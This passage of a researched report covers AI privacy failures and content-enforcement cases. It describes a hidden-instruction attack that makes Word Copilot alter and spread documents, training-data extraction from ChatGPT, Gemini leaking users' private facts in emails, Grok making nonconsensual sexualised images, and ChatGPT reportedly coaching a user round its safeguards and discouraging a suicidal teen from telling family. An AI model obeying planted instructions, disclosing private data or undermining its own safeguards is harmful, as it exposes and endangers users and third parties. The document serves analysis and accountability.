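Other attacks do not need a way to send data out. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy published an attack on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot alter the document a user is drafting and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague later uses the new document as a source, the instructions can take effect again. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication but had not found a fix that covered every form of the attack.

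## User data exposed by software faults, sharing settings and memorised text

EchoLeak required an attacker who knew how Copilot worked. AI services also expose private data when nobody is attacking them, through faults in ordinary software or settings that users misunderstand. A model can also repeat personal details from its training text.

### Data shown to the wrong person

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of another user's conversations. Some may also have seen the first message of another user's new conversation.

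OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache (a fast temporary store). Requests from many users shared the same connections, and the library matched replies to requests by their order in a queue. If the server cancelled a request after sending it, the reply could stay behind and go to the next user. Most mix-ups caused an error, but if the stray reply matched the type of data the next request expected, the software accepted it as valid. A change to OpenAI's servers early that morning had sharply increased the number of cancellations.

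The same fault may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Strangers could have seen their names, email addresses, payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers, but not the full numbers. To see these details, somebody had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger.

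The victims had done nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belong to the user who requested them. A content filter on the model would not have protected the payment details, because they never passed through the model.

Much larger exposures came to light in 2026. Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stores the conversations itself. A security researcher found that its misconfigured database gave outsiders access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. The total is his estimate, which he checked against a sample of more than a million messages. The database kept users' questions even if the model refused to answer them, and some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or how to make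 methamphetamine.

302.ai, a Hong Kong service that also resells access to many models, left 17.6 million files open to anyone on the internet. They included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that Cybernews found the files in early August 2026 and that the company closed access about a month later. Ordinary access control would have prevented both exposures. No one has established whether criminals copied either collection.

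Criminals look for such data. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026, each containing a fake but traceable secret such as a password or a private web address. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at at least three companies that host models. In several cases, outsiders tried to use the stolen credentials within hours. Somebody also opened test links days after Moore had sent them under a "zero retention" setting, which is supposed to prevent storage. A user's privacy can therefore depend on intermediaries the user has never heard of, even if the model's developer protects its own systems well.

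### Shared chats in search results

In 2025, ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box to let search engines find it. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). One researcher collected about 100,000, according to ETV Bharat's *Hundreds Of Personal Claude Chats Surfaced On Google Search Exposing Sensitive Information* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reports that the conversations included mental health disclosures, confessions of crimes and evaluations of job applicants.

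OpenAI removed the option on July 31, 2025. Its security chief said it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*). No attacker was involved. The users had formally agreed by ticking a box, but that is weak evidence that they understood the consequences, and the job applicants had not ticked anything.

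A similar exposure affected Claude in July 2026, when Google listed at least 200 shared chats, some containing résumés or health information, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up in Google search*. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, mentions reports of others containing the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, which would let a reader take the money. Anthropic told users in Claude's sharing menu that anyone with the link could view the chat, but did not mention search engines. The company said the links became searchable only after people posted them somewhere public, such as a forum (Axios, *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026).

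That may be true, but Anthropic had also made a technical mistake. A website can keep a page out of search results by sending a "noindex" instruction with it. It can also use a file called robots.txt to tell search engines not to fetch certain pages. Anthropic did both, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. Google obeyed the robots.txt file and never fetched the pages, so it never received the noindex instruction. Google can still list an address it finds on another site, even if it hasn't read the page.

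Removing the robots.txt block would have let the noindex instruction work, but only with search engines that obey it. Requiring viewers to log in under a name the user had approved would give stronger protection. At present, Anthropic lets anyone with the link open a shared chat without an account and see any bank figures Claude has quoted from the user's linked accounts.

### Personal details that a model has memorised

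A language model memorises some passages of its training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, even though each passage appeared in only one training document.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, even though chat training had seemed to prevent this. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the model's output matched their nine-terabyte collection of web text, but they then found a prompt that made it drop its chat style and produce raw internet text. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, each with at least 50 tokens in a row identical to text in the collection.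 Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained details that also appeared in the collection. The method worked on one version of ChatGPT and on no other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

An email address in a model's answer may be a guess based on clues in the prompt, such as Jane Smith's name and employer, rather than memorised text. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each personal detail was already in the prompt. When they excluded cases with strong clues, the models recovered almost none of the details in any of the 32 languages tested. They conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated the danger, but they tested only old, small models, with at most 13 billion parameters.

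Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models of up to 671 billion parameters. They used emails from the failed energy company Enron that US regulators had made public. They chose 200 employees whose addresses did not follow a common pattern, and invented 100 other addresses to control for guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three open-weight models, never produced an invented address. It recalled 31 of the real ones (15.5%), and 74 (37%) after the researchers trained it further on factual questions that contained no email addresses.

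This matters because developers routinely give models extra training to improve them. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the change. The result is good evidence that not all such leakage is guesswork. But the Enron emails are a single, widely copied collection, and a person whose details appear on one obscure page may be much safer.

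In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) recovered memorised contact details from English web pages by translating the surrounding text into Italian, Spanish, French or German. Testing privacy only in English could therefore underestimate the risk.

The evidence on leading commercial models is thinner. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports that it detected no personal information in the text its newer Gemini models had memorised. That is reassuring, but Google was testing its own models, and the result does not show what a determined attacker could extract. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that people could still extract memorised books from commercial models. Models memorise books more easily than a private phone number because many copies of the books circulate online.

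The people at risk may never have used the product. A developer can protect them by deleting their details before training, or by using differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can influence the model. Let *A* be the training method, *D* and *D′* two sets of training data that differ in one record, and *S* any set of possible trained models. Differential privacy requires that:

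> Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

If ε and δ are small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without the record. This is a weaker form of the non-interference described earlier. Setting both to zero would protect the record completely, but the model could then learn nothing from its data.

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in a test of about a million training passages, while every earlier Gemma model trained without the method showed some. Nazare and colleagues note that differential privacy is costly and makes models less useful. It also protects a detail less well when it appears in many records.

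### Why the same words can be harmless or a breach

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A phone number on a plumber's website is an advertisement, for example, but the same number in the files of a women's refuge could put somebody in danger. A flow has five elements: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one can turn an appropriate flow into a violation.

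| Information | Flow that people expected | Flow that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber's payment details | From OpenAI to the subscriber, to manage the account | From OpenAI to another subscriber |
| An evaluation of a job applicant | From a manager to ChatGPT and perhaps a colleague, in confidence | From ChatGPT's website to anyone using a search engine |
| An employee's email address | From the employee to business contacts, for work | From a model to anyone who asks |

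In each row, the information stayed the same while the recipient changed. A content filter that receives only the text can't detect that change. Blocking every name and phone number would also stop the subscriber from seeing her own account.

Even researchers' labels for personal information depend on context. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe their extra training data as free of personal information, yet one of their sample questions asks for a named person's birthday. The answer came from Wikipedia, where the birthday is public, but it would be private on a patient's hospital form.

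AI agents make such judgements harder because they carry information from one setting to another. In an experiment in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote and sent emails while it had access to remembered facts about a user. Without any prompt injection, it disclosed 71% of those facts to an outside recipient at least once, including a miscarriage and heavy drinking, although the conversations that prompted the emails had not mentioned them.

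Nissenbaum's theory explains what went wrong in these cases, but it doesn't supply the norms. For example, people disagree about whether an assistant that knows of a user's illness should mention it when emailing the user's employer to ask for time off, so a company has to decide or ask the user.

### What filters for personal data can do

Filters for personal data look for details such as card numbers, email addresses and names. The simplest filters match patterns, while others use a language model to recognise less regular forms, such as an email address with "at" in place of the @ sign. Companies can run them on training text, on what employees paste into a chatbot or on a model's answers. They work best on information that has a fixed format and almost never belongs in the text, such as a card number in a training document.

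Protections work much less well when information is sensitive because of its meaning. Gemini disclosed only 10% of the items that *FORGETMENOT* classed as identifiers, but nearly everything in several other categories. For example, a sentence about a man whose family disinherited him after he came out as gay contains no number to match, but his friends could recognise him from it without his name.

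Filters also flag too much. Google acknowledges that the tool it used to test Gemini applies broad rules and probably overestimates the amount of personal information. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains that a match proves little by itself, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address. The researchers therefore counted only addresses that appeared in the training data. They found 374 real Enron addresses after giving an older open model, GPT-J, 5,000 blank email headers. A company that filters live answers usually can't make this check, so it must either block many invented addresses or let some real ones through.

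### The duty to report

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Accidents count, so the 2023 cache error fits the definition even though nobody attacked the system. The organisation responsible must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must normally also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notification of the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

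The threshold depends on the danger to the people concerned, whereas Microsoft's confidentiality classes depend mainly on harm to the business. A leaked list of encrypted messages might fall below the threshold if the key is safe. Chat histories that link named users to questions about suicide would almost certainly exceed it.

Shared chats are harder to classify, because the company's security may have worked as designed. They fit better under another GDPR rule, which requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention. OpenAI could point to its tick box, but that defence is weaker when the chat is about somebody else. For memorised data, the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is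 insignificant. It is less clear when a single memorised phone number in an answer becomes a reportable breach.

An ordinary jailbreak triggers none of these duties. If a user gets a chatbot to produce a forbidden recipe, no personal data are exposed, so the GDPR sets no deadline for telling anyone. The company can largely decide whether to investigate, as Barton-Cooper found when xAI sent only an automated reply to his report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but its definition centres on harm that has happened, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure, whereas the GDPR requires a report when harm is likely enough.

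The difference is partly practical. A person who learns of a data leak can cancel a card, change a password or warn a relative. When a jailbreak produces weapons instructions, the company usually can't identify the future victims, so notifying individuals would achieve little. But that is a poor reason for having no duty to tell the authorities, who could warn other developers or investigate the user.

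## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs. Anyone who knew the people in these pictures could recognise them, whereas a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions may have no identifiable victim. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, so his companies ran the model that made the images and the site that published them.

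### What Grok allowed and what X restricted

On December 29, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, including by removing people's clothes, The Independent reports. Use surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Grok published its results on X, so a single request could both create and distribute an image.

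X's first restriction, on January 8 or 9 (reports differ), limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. Fewer people could then misuse the feature, but paying users could still make the same images. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

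There is little evidence on how well these restrictions worked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that produced the most widely quoted count, analysed images only up to January 8. It later found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still public on January 15. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

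### How researchers counted the images

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that the feature produced in 11 days. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At the same rates, the feature would have produced about 3 million sexualised images in total, including about 23,300 of children, or one every 41 seconds.

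Sampling error makes little difference to the larger figure but matters more for the images of children, where the 95% confidence interval is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Sorting mistakes could also matter. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images and nobody checked, about 20 of the 101 would be errors.

The New York Times (2026) estimated more cautiously that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's total is higher partly because it included men and children and covered 11 days rather than nine. In a third study, the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

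None of these figures is a count of crimes. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, goes too far in writing that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because CCDH estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children, and courts might not find all of them illegal. But even if only one in ten of the 3 million images was made without consent, Grok would have produced 300,000 such images in 11 days.

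### A missing filter rather than a bypass

Most accounts describe users making these images with simple requests, which Grok fulfilled without a jailbreak. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed its safeguards or never built them. She cites reports of internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. X announced a restriction on January 14, about two weeks after the surge began, which suggests that one was technically possible.

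The distinction affects who is to blame. Someone who spends days defeating a well-made filter bears much of the responsibility, but a company that releases an image editor without one can expect ordinary users to misuse it. Bug bounties would have helped little, because researchers had hardly any safeguard to get past.

A good filter for these edits is still hard to build. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be an advertisement, a holiday photo or a humiliating fake, and the image doesn't show whether she agreed to it. A filter that compares the original photograph with the result can detect that an edit exposes more of someone's body, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with the request. But blocking such edits would also stop a swimwear shop from editing a consenting model's photo, unless the shop could prove her consent.

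### Harm to someone who never used the system

The content failure in this episode harmed the person depicted, so its effects were not limited to the user who asked for the image. She had not agreed to any of this and may not have had an account. Publishing the image was itself the harm, whereas instructions for making a weapon cause harm only if a reader acts on them. X could delete a post but not the copies other people had saved.

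The availability of the same help elsewhere also matters less here, because each new fake harms a particular person, however many fakes of other people exist. Someone determined to make one could have used a "nudify" app, which alters photographs to make people appear undressed. But Grok made it much easier because it was built into a large social network. The New York Times found that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images) on other websites.

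A harder case is an image that its maker never shares. It probably does less damage than one posted under the victim's name, and she may never learn of it. But she cannot ensure that it stays private, and the exposed chat databases described earlier show that AI services do not always keep users' files safe.

These images are also an invasion of privacy, though of an unusual kind. Grok invented a body and joined it to a recognisable person, who lost control over how others saw her. It did not reveal what she looks like undressed, because it had no such information. The original photograph may have been public, but she had shared it as a portrait or a holiday picture, not for sexual display. In Nissenbaum's terms, the user broke the conditions on which she had shared it.

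The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, opened a formal inquiry into X. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that its UK counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office, also began an investigation. The rules on reporting data breaches fit this case badly, because no one had to breach X's security. Access control would not have helped much either, since the user could already see the photograph, so the defence that fits this invasion of privacy is a content filter.

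### Whom the laws bind

The British media regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once it knows about it. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that the platform must also have regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

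Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding on those duties.

Ofcom considered xAI separately from X. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The maker of an image model may therefore have no duty under the Act for pictures that a user makes but doesn't share.

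The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X did so, and whether it submitted a risk report before it added Grok's functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still pending when she wrote in December 2026. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 concerned other matters, including its paid blue checkmarks.

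The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's newest rule instead addresses the system that makes the images, a contrast that Tech Jacks Solutions also draws.

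That rule is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to its preamble, the ban applies to a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, in two cases:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
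- The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The second case fits the accusation against xAI, although the ban did not apply in January. Providers also have to correct misuse they observe or people report to them, including ways around their filters. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

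The Journal says the ban also applies to anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That seems too broad, because the AI Act's duties on users exempt people acting in a "purely personal non-professional activity", as the marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. They can still face punishment under criminal law.

| Law | User | Platform | Maker of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
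| UK Online Safety Act | Separate criminal offences apply | Must assess risks, limit exposure and remove illegal images | Bound only if its service falls within the Act |
| EU Digital Services Act | No duty to assess risks | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks | Affected mainly through the platform that adds its model |
| US Take It Down Act | Must not publish such images | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty to build a filter |
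| EU AI Act ban | Must not make such images in professional use | Bound if it also provides or professionally uses the system | Must not market a system for this purpose, or one without adequate safeguards |

The EU ban leaves out much of what people did with Grok. It covers images that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither. The ban would usually not cover a fake picture of an adult colleague in a bikini, although X promised to stop that kind of edit.

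Enforcement has started slowly. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) puts the number at nine of the ten most popular, and reports that six of the ten fully undressed a test image for free. The sites' only safeguard was a checkbox for users to confirm they had consent. Under the regulation, tools intended for intimate images are expected to collect and demonstrate consent reliably, which a tick from the person uploading the photo can't do.

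Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new prohibitions when it has not enforced its existing ones. After more than ten months, neither Ofcom nor the Commission has ruled on X's handling of Grok's images, which supports her view. But the DSA applies to platforms, and many nudifier sites are not very large platforms. The new ban applies to the companies behind those sites and can require a filter before anyone has made an image.

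### X's position and the free-expression objections

In early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Users who deliberately made sexualised images of real people deserve blame, and punishment may deter some of them. But punishment comes after the victim has been hurt, and an anonymous user may be difficult to find. The warning also does not explain why the company let its own model make the images.

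Musk accused the UK government of looking for an excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly. Ofcom replies that it judges whether platforms have taken appropriate steps against illegal content, and doesn't tell them which posts to take down. That only partly answers the accusation, because a platform that faces a fine of 10% of its revenue has a strong incentive to block lawful pictures too, just as a strict classifier blocks harmless chemistry questions.

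The objection is strongest for political satire and barely applies to fake nudes of classmates. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them politicians. According to the EU's preamble, the ban does restrict free expression, but the restriction is justified because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people without their consent. Cartoons remain legal, as do fakes that show no intimate parts, so a satirist who can't use a realistic nude of a prime minister still has many other ways to mock her.

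Developers of open models have a different worry, because they cannot monitor how people use a model once it is published. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, argued during the drafting that providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable for other people's jailbreaks. The final text partly reflects this view. Under it, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, taking open-source release into account. But a provider must still anticipate foreseeable ways around a filter that need no significant technical modification, so it isn't a complete defence that a user jailbroke the model.

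### Why these filters are hard to test

Anthropic could invite hundreds of people to attack its weapons filter and then grade the forbidden answers they obtained. No company can run such an open contest for sexual images of children, because making or possessing a successful entry would be a crime in many countries. An outsider who finds such a failure by accident can't safely save the image as proof. Microsoft's refusal to accept reports of this material makes sense for the same reason.

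Testers can avoid digitally undressing a real adult by using a synthetic image. Shultz and Mantzarlis, for example, uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist. This approach does not work for images of children, because the EU also counts wholly synthetic abuse images as abuse material.

The EU regulation's ban on child abuse material does not prevent red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, if national law recognises a defence for people who act with a legitimate right. The same test could therefore be lawful in one country and criminal in another. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a product's release, but that work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

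Developers can test parts of the system with lawful material. They can check a nudity classifier on pictures of consenting adults and an age estimator on ordinary photographs of clothed children, or measure how often the model refuses a written request before it generates anything. Good results on each part don't guarantee that the whole system works. If the nudity classifier misses 2% of cases and the age estimator misses 5%, a filter that needs both to flag an image would miss about 7% if their errors were independent. The true figure could be much higher if each classifier performs worse on images that combine nudity and a child, which neither was tested on.

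In hash-matching, a platform computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a database of fingerprints from images that investigators have already identified. Staff don't have to look at the images, but the method can't recognise a picture that a model has just made. Measures that Ofcom announced in November 2026 would require relevant services to use hash-matching, and some platforms may also have to detect previously unknown material automatically, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. Ofcom expects the measures to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves.

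The lack of direct tests makes it harder to show that safeguards meet the EU's standard. They count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. In a country without a clear legal defence for testers, a provider may have to demonstrate this from indirect tests and the failures that users report.

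## Reading conversations to enforce content rules

The people in Grok's images took no part in the conversations that harmed them. In other cases, the user is in danger or a danger to others. The company then has to judge the user's conduct, sometimes from months of messages, and decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI is defending lawsuits over two such cases. In one, a teenager died by suicide, and in the other, a user whose account OpenAI had banned killed eight people.

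### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. No court has yet ruled on their allegations about his chats.

In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They say OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

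If these figures are right, they show the weakness of judging each message separately. A company that acted only on scores above 90% would have reviewed 23 messages over several months, from a user who allegedly exchanged as many as 650 a day with the chatbot. The steep rise is alarming even if many of the messages were ambiguous. The last image Adam uploaded reportedly scored 0% for self-harm, although anyone who had read the earlier conversations would have understood it. The Raines allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, which would have revealed the danger.

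On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines also cite OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Cisco's testers exploited a similar weakness, but a distressed teenager can run into it without intending an attack.

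### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and at least partly blames his "misuse" of it. The company says Adam told the chatbot that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months.

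OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for teenagers and forbid users to bypass its safeguards or use ChatGPT for self-harm. Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that the company also invokes Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. That defence raises the question of whether text written by a company's own model counts as somebody else's content.

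OpenAI claims that Adam circumvented its safeguards, which would be a kind of jailbreak. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. Whatever the court decides about liability, circumvention is a weak excuse when a safeguard meant to protect the user fails. A company can treat someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request about weapons as an opponent, but the same persistence from a suicidal person is a warning sign.

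In February 2026, a California judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The families were still pursuing their claims in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

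The evidence has also led to a dispute over privacy. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Readers who have seen only the excerpts can't tell how representative they are.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

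On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and a sibling at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teaching assistant and five students at a nearby school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT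 activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it tries not to over-enforce its rules because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

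A referral might not have prevented the killings. Police already knew about her mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. But knowing about her chats might have led them to take those facts more seriously.

### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Staff can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and would report the account banned in June 2025 if they found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

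Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had changed its criteria but had received no answer by publication. The date matters because, if the change came before the attack, OpenAI could have reconsidered the accounts it had already banned. Solomon later said the company would review old cases under the new standards and report to the RCMP any that qualified. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, which covered the agreement in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

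The federal government threatened legislation if OpenAI did not make changes, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms, The Logic reports. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had failed to warn police about chats it had flagged, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

That month, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (paNOW, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist behind the story says the chatbot taught her how to get around its own safeguards. If so, OpenAI's content safeguards failed, not just its process for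 warning the police.

### From an automated flag to a warning

Enforcement of this kind has four steps:

1. **Automated flag.** A classifier marks messages for attention.
2. **Human review.** A reviewer reads the surrounding conversation to distinguish a plan from a crime novel, a research question or a passing angry remark.
3. **Account action.** The company warns the user, limits what the account can do, or bans it. A court can also intervene. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
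4. **Referral.** The company tells somebody who can act outside the app, usually the police if the user threatens others, or a relative if the user is at risk.

The Raines allege that Adam's case never got past the first step. Van Rootselaar's reached the third, and OpenAI decided against the fourth.

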